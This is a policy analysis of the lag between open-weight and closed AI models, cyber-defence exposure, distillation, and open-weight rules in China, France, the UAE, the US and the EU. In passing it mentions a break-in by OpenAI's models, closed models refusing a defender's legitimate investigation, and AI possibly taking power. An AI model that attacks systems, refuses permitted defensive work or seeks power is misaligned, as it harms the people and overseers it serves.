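Estimates of how far behind GLM-5.2 alone is range from two months or less to almost seven months. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), compared models on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combined tests in hacking, programming, science and mathematics.

| Who estimated it | Closed model with similar results | When that model came out | Lag |
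|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, the developer | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | April 2026 or later | Two months or less |
| yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Almost 7 months |

Developers can tune their models to public tests, deliberately or by training on text that contains the answers. CAISI therefore wrote a private programming test in which models had to rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, all three scored between 91% and 96%. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost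 a factor of two relative to private tests.

Tests can also underestimate open-weight models when testers use outside hosts, since a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximise their performance.

The figures also depend on what "behind" means. yaroslavvb counts the time since a closed model first reached the same score. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4's score of 51 after 3.4 months, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60, and the lag does not show how long an open-weight model would take to reach that score. Epoch AI's average lag has the same limitation. It was only four months, but the 8-point gap in 2026 is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart.

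### What a lag in months leaves out

A weaker model may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. K3 completed the whole attack in the simulation The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. If K3's true chance of success is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. But a real company might notice the first failures, whereas the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

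Repeated attempts are also cheaper with open-weight models. AISI calculates that a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, though each would be less likely to succeed.

The average lag between open-weight and closed models can hide sudden jumps in the abilities of closed models. In April 2026, AISI observed some of the largest increases in hacking ability since it began testing, from GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from February, but AISI warns that this does not predict how soon an open-weight model will match those from April.

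For many purposes, the important date is when a model first becomes good enough for a particular job. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which thinks closed models became far more useful in November 2025 and open-weight models reached the same standard between April and July 2026, five to eight months later. An attacker would similarly care about when a model can complete a planned attack, regardless of its average score.

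### How long defenders are exposed

Suppose a closed model shows that AI can find a certain kind of software flaw, and defenders need twelve months to repair the affected systems. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, attackers can use it for the remaining eight months against systems still unrepaired.

If preparing the defences takes D months and the lag is L months, the exposed period is D − L, or zero if the defences are ready before the lag ends. The table gives this period in months.

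| Time to prepare defences | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 months | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 18 months | 14 | 11 | 8 |

Speeding up defence by a month shortens the exposed period as much as a month of extra lag does, so a government that cannot influence foreign developers can still shorten it by helping hospitals and power companies repair their systems sooner.

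The calculation assumes that defenders begin as soon as the closed model appears. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the strongest closed models, but many defenders lack that access. A hospital that first gets a suitable tool when the open weights come out starts in month four and is exposed for the full twelve months. The calculation also assumes that nobody misuses the closed model before the open weights come out.

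Some defences need constant renewal. Developers of the Firefox browser publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, and the code can reveal the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Months of warning about this ability would help only if the developers used the time to deliver fixes sooner after publishing them.

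After the lag, a developer outside the leading closed companies can match a dangerous ability. Whether the ability then spreads depends on the most permissive country's rules. If every capable country forbids publication, the model that matches it in month four stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can monitor its use. But if one country allows publication, anyone in the world can have a copy that month.

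Persuading the most permissive country to change its rule can also give defenders more time when developers elsewhere are further behind. By Raschka's figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by about three months and Ergo by about six. If China banned open-weight releases and Ergo were the strongest open-weight model left, the exposed period would fall from nine months to six for defences that take twelve months.

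### Whether governments can wait for the first harm

In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models limits how dangerous open weights can be. He estimates the lag at about six months and expects it to stay there. He considers the danger that AI systems might try to take power from humans. If developers learn to make closed models safe, he argues, those models will have six months to warn people and help them prepare before equally strong open-weight models appear. He admits that nobody currently knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, and that closed models will be dangerous too if this doesn't change.

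Alexander is more worried about criminals and terrorists, but he expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious harm, when hackers do billions of dollars of damage. He thinks biological attacks would give a similar warning, because AI will make them twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times deadlier. He therefore opposes spending political effort on a ban now, although he doubts that open weights can last.

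A ban after the first attack would not recall the model the attackers had used, and could only stop stronger ones from being released. Alexander also writes of "the government" as if there were only one. If a model published in China helped someone attack an American city, the US could ban American releases, but stronger models could still come from China or France unless those countries acted too. The October 2026 attacks on South Korean banks used Chinese open-weight models, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro within weeks of the attacks. Alexander could reply that those attacks did far too little damage to be the kind of warning he means.

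He also concedes that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that nobody may attempt one while the models are only slightly helpful. He thinks it more likely that better models would make attacks more frequent, or that hacking would alarm governments first. Waiting is easier to defend for hacking, because attacks happen every day and are likely to reveal a new ability early.

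### How distillation ties the lag to closed models

Open-weight developers can keep up by distillation, or training on a closed model's answers, which can be much cheaper than developing an ability independently. Their lag therefore depends partly on which models and abilities the leaders put on sale, along with other factors such as the supply of chips.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to improve Kimi K3. The allegation is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3's test results are consistent with it. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn much more about ordinary programming than about attacks. K3 does well on general tests but much worse on ExploitBench.

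This evidence is circumstantial, because a company that gave little attention to hacking when training its model would produce the same pattern. Chinese models are also not always weakest at hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of a closed model from February 2026, while its overall ability was similar to that of one from December 2025.

The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Because of the June export order, the public had access to Fable for less than three weeks before Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. That might have been enough time for a final round of post-training, but not for building most of the model. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

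According to @IT, closed developers object to distillation as a breach of their terms of service rather than as copyright infringement, because the legal status of models is uncertain. A more direct defence is to withhold the strongest model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. If distillation matters, withholding it should lengthen the lag, giving a strict country some influence over when developers in a permissive one can publish a comparable model. Withholding the model also keeps it from defenders who are not approved customers.

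### Open weights as a defence

Running a model locally keeps defenders' data private and their access secure. Researchers can also study the weights directly, as AISI's Model Transparency team does in some of its safety research.

Open weights helped Hugging Face defend itself when it investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models. After closed models refused to help, the American company used GLM-5.2, whose weights a Chinese company had published. A safeguard that reacts to attack code cannot easily distinguish an attacker's request from a victim's.

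Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving trusted defenders versions that refuse less. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that only a few hundred approved organisations have access to the American models that are best at hacking, and that nobody compiling such a list can predict who will be attacked next. It concludes that open models may be the only realistic option for most states and businesses in the near term.

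Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Zhang adds that attackers need to find only one weakness while defenders must protect everything, and that defenders cannot fully trust AI tools that make mistakes. He cites an early poll of experts in which most thought AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term.

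Hugging Face has expert staff and plenty of hardware, so its experience is weak evidence of what a small hospital could do. GLM-5.2 was useful even though it was well behind the best closed models at hacking. A limit only on stronger releases would have left it available, although defenders may need better tools against future attacks.

### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

Vinicius Santana Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights could move risks instead of reducing them. He expects people who lose legal access to turn to unofficial copies, foreign cloud companies, and suppliers outside Western regulation, where authorities can see less of what they do. Countries without the hardware to train their own models would also become more dependent on foreign services. Only 39 countries host public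 cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the processors that AI models usually run on.

His evidence that people evade restrictions comes mostly from other kinds of control. American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using AI tools their organisations had prohibited. This evidence makes some evasion likely, but it does not show how many people would look for a banned model or what they would do with it. If some people gave up, that would reduce the total risk even if the remaining users were harder to monitor.

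Gomes also argues that restricting open weights misses part of the problem, because closed models are vulnerable too. In one study, researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to weaken a closed model's safeguards with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. But a company that sells fine-tuning can inspect its customers' examples and cut off access.

He accepts that restrictions can work better when people have a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. Many ordinary users would probably be willing to use such an alternative, but people who want to avoid supervision would not.

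## Why China, France, the UAE and the United States have favoured open weights

A restriction in one country can move users to foreign models only while another capable country lets its developers publish. The governments of China, France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States have all allowed open-weight release so far, and each has encouraged it at some point. A government may support it to gain influence abroad or independence from foreign suppliers, while a company usually publishes to attract customers, investors or staff. Open release depends on both, because a government can forbid it and a company can keep its weights private.

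### What China and its companies gain

Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026. Two days later, China's state news agency, Xinhua, presented the model as part of a Chinese effort to bring advanced AI to less developed countries. *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (Xinhua, 2026) contrasts this effort with a "closed" Western approach in which a few companies and nations monopolise the benefits.

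Xinhua cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of the past year's downloads, more than any other country's. It also cites the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, for a total of over 10 billion downloads worldwide. These figures are weak evidence of how many people depend on the strongest Chinese models, because one automated system can download a file many times and most Hugging Face downloads are very small models. The number of variants is better evidence, since making one takes some work. By March 2026, people had made more variants of Alibaba's models than of Google's and Meta's combined.

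Webster describes several ways the Chinese government benefits from open weights. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 showed that China was closer to the United States in AI than most people had thought. People who build on Chinese technology may think better of China, and those who use Qwen may buy more from Chinese cloud companies. Cheap open models also put pressure on American companies' prices while Washington is restricting China's supply of chips.

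Chinese companies have their own reasons for releasing open weights. DeepSeek's release attracted worldwide attention, which helps a start-up find investors and staff. Chinese developers also have too few chips to serve large numbers of users while training their next models. If they publish the weights, other companies can run the models on their own hardware. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds that openness helped companies trailing the leaders win trust and brand recognition, although it cost them revenue.

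These commercial reasons could weaken without any change in government policy. Free copies compete with a developer's own paid service, which matters more once the developer is well known. Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence already requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, and Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship model without the weights. A company with plenty of chips would also have less need for others to run its models. MiniMax, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and plans a second listing in Shanghai, was still preparing an open-weight model with 2.7 trillion weights that summer, according to The Standard's *China's MiniMax plans to launch giant 2.7 trillion parameter model* (2026). Shareholders may welcome the publicity of such a release at first and later ask why the company gives away its most expensive product.

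### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

In a speech on the international development of AI at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, China's leader, Xi Jinping, called for encouraging "open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Moonshot published K3's weights ten days later, and the speech was easy to read as official approval.

Webster traces the phrase "open source and openness" to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. The phrase then referred to sharing technology in general, and it still covers more than publishing weights. Xi's second view was a call to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control, a term that can mean an AI system acting against its operators' wishes but has wider meanings in Chinese policy.

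The speech therefore left officials free to allow or restrict releases. They had already allowed DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and they later allowed K3. Webster infers that they did not consider the risks of these models unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissent at home would change their minds, because the authorities already closely monitor online activity and check users' identities, and the strongest models need expensive hardware. He thinks a growing threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change their minds.

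### What Announcement 48 would control

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed, in Announcement No. 48, adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, and the rest concern medicine and solar power. China has had the catalogue since 2001. It added algorithms in 2020, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

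The draft would prohibit the export of six AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17. *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international law firm Akin, summarises both groups. The prohibited technologies include AI that writes malicious code, adapts it to avoid detection and can attack critical infrastructure, defence systems or core government systems. They also include some AI agents for use in those systems, and models trained on China's "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and offered as services.

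The technologies that would need a licence include AI tools that find software vulnerabilities and meet certain benchmarks. They also include models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could endanger national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. The most significant for open weights is the "core technology" of large models, including their weights, source code and architecture.

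The Commerce Ministry told journalists that it wanted to keep dangerous technology from people who might misuse it and to encourage open source and cooperation, according to IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on the strongest general models are mainly meant to protect intellectual property. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, similarly said in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) that the catalogue could prevent other countries from "cherry-picking" China's most advanced technologies.

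The motive affects how far the controls might eventually go. If officials worry about hacking, they can restrict models that are good at hacking and allow the rest. If they mainly want to protect Chinese companies' inventions, they would have reason to restrict even harmless leading models, because every open release of a leading model gives some of those inventions away. A government could still accept that loss in return for influence abroad.

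### Any one of three tests

Accounts of the draft differ on which large models it covers. A Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times described models that either were trained on important data and had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten. On that reading, a very large model trained only on ordinary data might not be covered unless it ranked in the top ten.

Lawyers who analysed the draft treat the training-data entry and the core-technology entry as separate. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by a Beijing law firm that lists the draft's annex among its sources, describes the tests for core technology as alternatives. ChinaTalk and Akin read them the same way. The entry would cover a model that meets any one of these conditions:

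- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It has a "global leading" level of ability, which a note defines as a place in the world's top ten.

The important-data entry has its own exceptions, including one for data that anyone can lawfully obtain. Another covers models in which important data make up no more than 0.1% of the training data, if the developer meets several conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing those data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal notes that these exceptions do not exempt a model from the core-technology entry, so a developer that used no important data could still need a licence because of its model's size.

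The operations test would have covered no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold. The Biden administration chose the same threshold for its short-lived control on closed model weights.

The size test covers more Chinese models because many of them, like Kimi K3, use only some of their weights for each fragment of text. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion weights on 40 trillion fragments, and the model uses 50 billion weights for each fragment. At six operations per active weight per fragment, training takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. This is about an eighth of the compute threshold, but the model is just large enough to meet the size test. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, had reached 2 trillion weights by October. A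 developer could avoid the test by building a slightly smaller model, but Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights.

The ranking test is the hardest to apply. It can be based on overall performance, specialised abilities, safety, training efficiency or how much people use a model, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. Different rankings often disagree. GLM-5.2 has only 753 billion weights, but in June it ranked second on a leaderboard for building web pages. If that leaderboard counted, GLM-5.2 would have needed a licence when it was new. The test applies at the time of export, so a model can stop meeting it as competitors improve, whereas its size does not change.

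Together the tests would probably cover nearly every Chinese open-weight model strong enough to matter for the permissive-country argument. The draft's treatment of open release for covered models therefore matters most.

### Publishing a model for the first time

The draft excludes AI technology already in the public domain, for example through an open-source release or an academic paper. Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but its weights were public before the draft appeared, so the controls would not apply to them. The controls could still apply to unpublished material such as Moonshot's training code.

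Publishing a model's weights for the first time probably counts as an export, with the exclusion applying only afterwards. The Commerce Ministry listed open-sourcing AI technology among the exports that would qualify for "automatic licensing and other convenience measures", and said companies could basically export as soon as they had filed the paperwork. If the exclusion already covered a first release, a company would not need even an automatic licence.

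The US published exclusion requires no prior permission. China's draft would let officials see a covered release before it happened. They might approve every application at first, but they could slow down or tighten the procedure later. Thorbecke's *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* opens with the same conclusion, that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

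Akin notes that the easier licence would cover only restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. A developer could not use it to publish an attack tool on the prohibited list or a model trained on core data. If such a model became public anyway, perhaps through a leak, the exclusion for public technology would apparently apply to later copies, but whoever first exported it could still be punished.

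The draft would restrict closed services less than sharing weights. A Chinese company could let foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API without a technology-export licence. Installing the model on computers abroad would count as an export, though the terms would be easier if the company owned the cloud service there. In principle this would give Chinese developers one more reason to sell access instead of publishing weights, although an automatic licence would be a small burden.

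The rules would also make it harder for a developer to leave China to publish. The export duties cover transferring a technology to a foreign owner and placing its Chinese owner under foreign control. ChinaTalk connects this with Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. A laboratory that wanted to move its unpublished weights to a more permissive country could face the same problem.

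### The registration duty and the state of the draft

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any technology in the draft, even if it does not yet need a licence. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect and covers exports that were already under way. Four kinds of export require registration: transferring ownership abroad, licensing a technology for use abroad, placing the owner under foreign control, and anything else the ministry specifies later.

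It is unclear whether an open release requires registration. Jincheng Tongda & Neal gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second kind. An open licence also lets people abroad use the weights, but the required information is better suited to an ordinary sale. According to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a company must name the recipient, the destination country and the expected value of the export. A public download has no particular recipient or destination and usually no price. But ChinaTalk notes that the form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and suggests that this may refer to open-sourcing. Companies must decide for themselves whether a transaction requires registration.

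Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, nineteen days after the registration duty began. The model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it is presumably also above the size threshold. The duty did not stop this release, whether or not Moonshot had to register the model.

ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration duty. It thinks officials want better data before they decide what to license. It also thinks developers have an incentive to publish large models quickly, because the final rule should not cover models that are already public when it arrives. The draft is meant to give the government more control, but it could lead developers to release some open models sooner.

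Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still describes the changes as proposed. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on the automatic licence for open releases, which remains a stated intention. The final text could narrow it, for example by excluding models that are good at finding software vulnerabilities. Even if the text stayed the same, a delay between a company's application and its release would also be a sign of change.

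### France, Mistral and independence

France supported open models before it had a leading AI company. In 2022 an international group of researchers coordinated by Hugging Face trained BLOOM on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and published the model's 176 billion weights. In 2023 former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris. That September the company released its first model by posting a BitTorrent link, under a licence that let anyone use the model commercially.

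The French government's main motive is independence from American and Chinese suppliers. A ministry or bank that runs a Mistral model on its own machines cannot lose access overnight, the way users of Claude Fable 5 did in June 2026. Mistral's success also gives France influence over European policy that it would not have if it only bought models from foreign suppliers.

France used that influence in late 2023, when EU institutions were negotiating the final text of the AI Act. In November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. They proposed codes of conduct instead, which would at first carry no penalties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who by then advised Mistral and held shares in it, also campaigned against strict rules. In December, the institutions agreed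 on an act that imposed binding duties, with lighter ones for many open models. President Emmanuel Macron then complained that Europe risked regulating technologies it would no longer produce.

Mistral's commitment to openness has been less steady than the government's. In February 2024 it released its strongest model, Mistral Large, without the weights, and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament were angry because they had heard Mistral presented as a European alternative to the American companies. A closed model could still have served French industrial policy, because it was French. Mistral later returned to publishing the weights of its large models, including Large 4 in autumn 2026.

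Open weights help Mistral sell to customers who want to keep control of their data, and it can charge them for installation, support and customised models. Mistral would have less reason to release weights if those customers accepted a service hosted on European machines. Signs of a move away from open weights would include Mistral keeping its next flagship closed, a foreign takeover, or French support for EU limits on publishing dangerous models. France cannot decide those limits alone, because it shares EU law with the other member states.

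### The UAE's Falcon and K2 Think

The UAE government's motives are harder to separate from the developers', because the main developers are public institutions or have close ties to the state. The Technology Innovation Institute, part of an Abu Dhabi government research council, released Falcon 40B in May 2023. The licence at first required some commercial users to pay royalties, but the institute dropped this requirement within days. In September it released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, but companies needed separate permission to offer it as a hosted service.

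Publishing Falcon's weights brought a small country attention from researchers and governments that would have had little reason to buy a closed model from Abu Dhabi. For a state-funded laboratory, the resulting influence can be worth more than licence fees. The UAE also wants an economy less dependent on oil, and AI models that work well in Arabic. In 2024 its research council announced a foundation to support open-source AI, with a commitment of $300 million.

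The UAE has been only partly independent of foreign AI technology. In September 2025 the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. They built it on a published Qwen model from Alibaba and offered it on chips from the American company Cerebras. The university has since trained a larger base model of its own, which reduces its reliance on Chinese weights but not on American chips.

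The UAE also shows why a permissive policy alone does not make a country important to the argument. The institute trained Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion weights, on 3.5 trillion fragments of text. This took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the number used in the largest Chinese training runs. K2 Think was much smaller than the leading Chinese models. If Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, the UAE could not immediately replace them.

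The UAE's position could change as it builds large data centres with American chips. A single decision in Abu Dhabi could also end its open releases, since the same leadership influences the policy and the main laboratories. The United States could press for this, because it controls the chips. The clearest evidence of a change would be a new flagship model offered only through a service, or a chip agreement with conditions on publishing weights.

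### The United States from 2024 to the AI Action Plan

In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to study the risks and benefits of powerful models with widely available weights. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, reported in July 2024 that there was too little evidence either to justify restricting such weights at the time or to rule out ever restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and be ready to act if a model crossed them, for example by limiting access to weights.

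NTIA's policy was permissive for the time being, with conditions for ending it. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, a week before DeepSeek's success alarmed investors in the American stock market. His administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, was much more favourable to open models and cited competition with other countries as a reason. It said: "We need to ensure America has leading open models founded on American values."

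The plan also gave practical reasons for favouring open models, which start-ups can build on without depending on one supplier, researchers can study, and organisations with sensitive data can run privately. It argued that open models could become global standards in some areas of business and research, which would give the country that made them an advantage. To encourage them, it proposed better access to computing power for start-ups and universities, and help for small businesses that wanted to adopt open models. It let each developer decide whether to publish.

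American companies have used that freedom in different ways, and Meta and OpenAI have each changed course without a new legal duty to do so. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta could publish its Llama models without hurting its business because selling access to them was not its main business. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed platform. In 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published, partly for safety reasons. OpenAI became more open, releasing gpt-oss in August 2025 after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open source.

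### The letter of July 2026 and Amodei's reply

The administration supported open models, but when Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, officials considered measures against Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other companies signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. The two aims in its title can conflict. A rule that lets Americans publish and use any open model also lets Chinese models spread in the United States, but a ban on Chinese models would deprive American start-ups of some of the best open weights.

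The three companies would all benefit from wider use of open models:

- Nvidia sells the chips that run them, whoever made the model, publishes models of its own and is buying Hugging Face.
- Microsoft rents out computing power and offers many developers' models through its cloud service. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it earns money from closed models too.
- Dell sells servers to organisations that want to run models on their own premises.

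Y Combinator, which organised a separate letter that week, invests in start-ups that use open weights to lower their costs. OpenAI, which later signed an open letter against regulating open weights, has a less obvious interest. It loses customers to cheap open models, but it also publishes some and may have wanted to avoid rules that would affect them. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they make the number of signatures poor evidence that open release is safe.

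Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied by calling for mandatory tests of both open and closed models instead of a ban. Testing could allow the release of harmless open-weight models that a general ban would block.

The same test could still affect open and closed models unequally. A closed model might pass because its developer filters requests and can suspend dangerous users. A fair test of an open-weight model would have to assume that people will remove its safeguards, so a model with the same abilities might fail. This difference is reasonable, but it would also help Anthropic against its open-weight competitors. The effects would depend largely on who ran the tests and whether failing would block publication.

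So far the US government has been more willing to restrict the use of Chinese models than the publication of American ones. The clearest sign of change would be if it included open models in its safety review, as MacCarthy proposes. A serious attack using an American open-weight model could lead to that change quickly, despite the legal obstacles.

### If one country withdrew

China's permissiveness matters most at present and is probably the easiest to end by official decision. The government can order companies to stop releasing weights without passing a law, and the draft catalogue would give it a regular procedure for doing so. But it has good reason to allow releases while they bring China users and influence, and the ministry has promised extra help for technology exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. A limit only on models with strong hacking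 abilities therefore seems more likely than a general ban.

American policy is harder to reverse by order, but it matters much less because the leading American companies already keep their best models closed. French policy looks the most stable, since openness serves the government's wish for independence and stricter rules would need EU agreement. But France has only one developer near the top, so if Mistral stopped releasing weights, the effect could be the same as a ban. The UAE can change course quickly, but that would have little immediate effect on the strongest model available.

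If only China stopped releasing open weights, the strongest new open-weight models would probably come from the United States or France. On Raschka's figures, the lag behind closed models might then double to about six months. The increase could be larger, because many developers in the United States and elsewhere build on Chinese weights. They could keep using the weights they had, but would eventually need another source of stronger ones.

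If Chinese companies stopped releasing open weights, the other countries' incentives could also change. Mistral or an American company could win users who had relied on Qwen or Kimi, which would make publishing weights more attractive. But Washington supports open models partly to compete with China, so its support might weaken. It is hard to know which effect would be stronger.

At least one country is more likely to keep allowing open releases of strong models if governments decide for unrelated local reasons than if they all respond to the same danger. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that China, France and the United States each have a 30% chance of ending such releases within two years. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three do so is 2.7%. If one shared event, such as a devastating attack, would determine all three decisions, the chance is 30%.

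## Whether strict rules spread abroad or countries compete to loosen them

Countries can influence one another's rules without signing an agreement. Companies sometimes follow a large market's strict rules everywhere because making one version of a product is cheaper than making several. If developers treated the EU's rules on AI models this way, the EU could make releases safer even in countries with looser laws. But governments may also loosen their rules one after another to avoid losing AI companies to rival countries, which would leave more countries where a developer can publish freely.

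### Bradford's five conditions

In *The Brussels Effect*, the law professor Anu Bradford (2012) argued that the EU exports many of its standards without treaties or other governments' cooperation. In a later example, the EU required phones to use USB-C ports, and Apple switched its new iPhones to USB-C worldwide because making two versions would have been wasteful. But when another EU law required Apple to admit rival app stores, Apple at first did so only in the EU, because software is easy to vary by location.

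Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the government must want strict ones. The people or companies the rules target must not be able to leave easily. Consumers, for example, mostly stay where they live, while investors can move their money abroad. Making separate versions of the product for different markets must also cost more than following the strict rule everywhere.

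The EU's market of about 450 million people gives it strong leverage over developers that sell access to their models. If OpenAI left, it would lose all its European subscriptions. A developer that gives its weights away has no subscriptions to lose, though it may earn money in Europe from a paid API or from licensing the weights to hosting companies.

Enforcement depends partly on whether officials can examine a model, and open weights make that easier. The EU's Joint Research Centre tests Chinese open-weight models on its own secure machines without negotiating special access with the developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). Officials need a developer's help to test a closed model as thoroughly. But the EU's capacity is limited. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts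 the staff of its evaluation unit at 36.

The EU's AI Act is strict in that it requires developers of the strongest models to test and document them, but it does not prohibit them from publishing the weights. Even if every developer in the world followed the act, many open releases would still go ahead after more testing.

Paying customers in Europe cannot easily move, so a company that wants their money has to follow EU law. A Beijing developer that only publishes weights may have no staff or property in Europe. The EU can still regulate the European companies that use its model, but that governs the model's use rather than its release.

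A developer that sells access to a model can add filters for European users, leave out a feature in Europe or launch there later. It is unlikely to train a separate model for Europe, so EU rules on training and testing should affect the model it sells elsewhere more than EU rules on filters do. A developer that publishes weights cannot keep separate versions for different countries after release.

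### What a developer loses by ignoring the EU

An open-weight developer that wants to follow the EU's rules has to follow them worldwide, which favours one strict standard. But a developer with no revenue in the EU can ignore those rules, and then anyone, including Europeans, can get a model made under looser ones.

Suppose that following the EU's rules would cost a developer €20 million. The developer will comply if it makes €200 million a year in Europe, but would rather give up the European market if it makes only €1 million. If a carmaker gave up that market, Europeans would lose access to its cars, but they can still download an open-weight model after its developer leaves, so the EU would have neither changed the model nor kept it out.

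The EU's hold over Chinese developers should grow as they sell more in Europe. *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (Zhang Ying, 2026) reports that Siemens has expanded its work with Alibaba's cloud business and is building Qwen into its software for managing products. Alibaba therefore has European business to protect. Moonshot would too if European hosting companies signed the paid agreements that Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence requires of large hosts.

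European demand for Chinese models also makes it harder for the EU to use that leverage. Zhang Ying reports that Floxy, an Estonian company, cut its costs by about 92% after moving to DeepSeek-V3. LB.ua mentions a leading German technology company dropping Mistral for Chinese models. A ban on these models would immediately hurt companies like these, but might do little harm to a developer in China.

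### What the AI Act requires of open-weight developers

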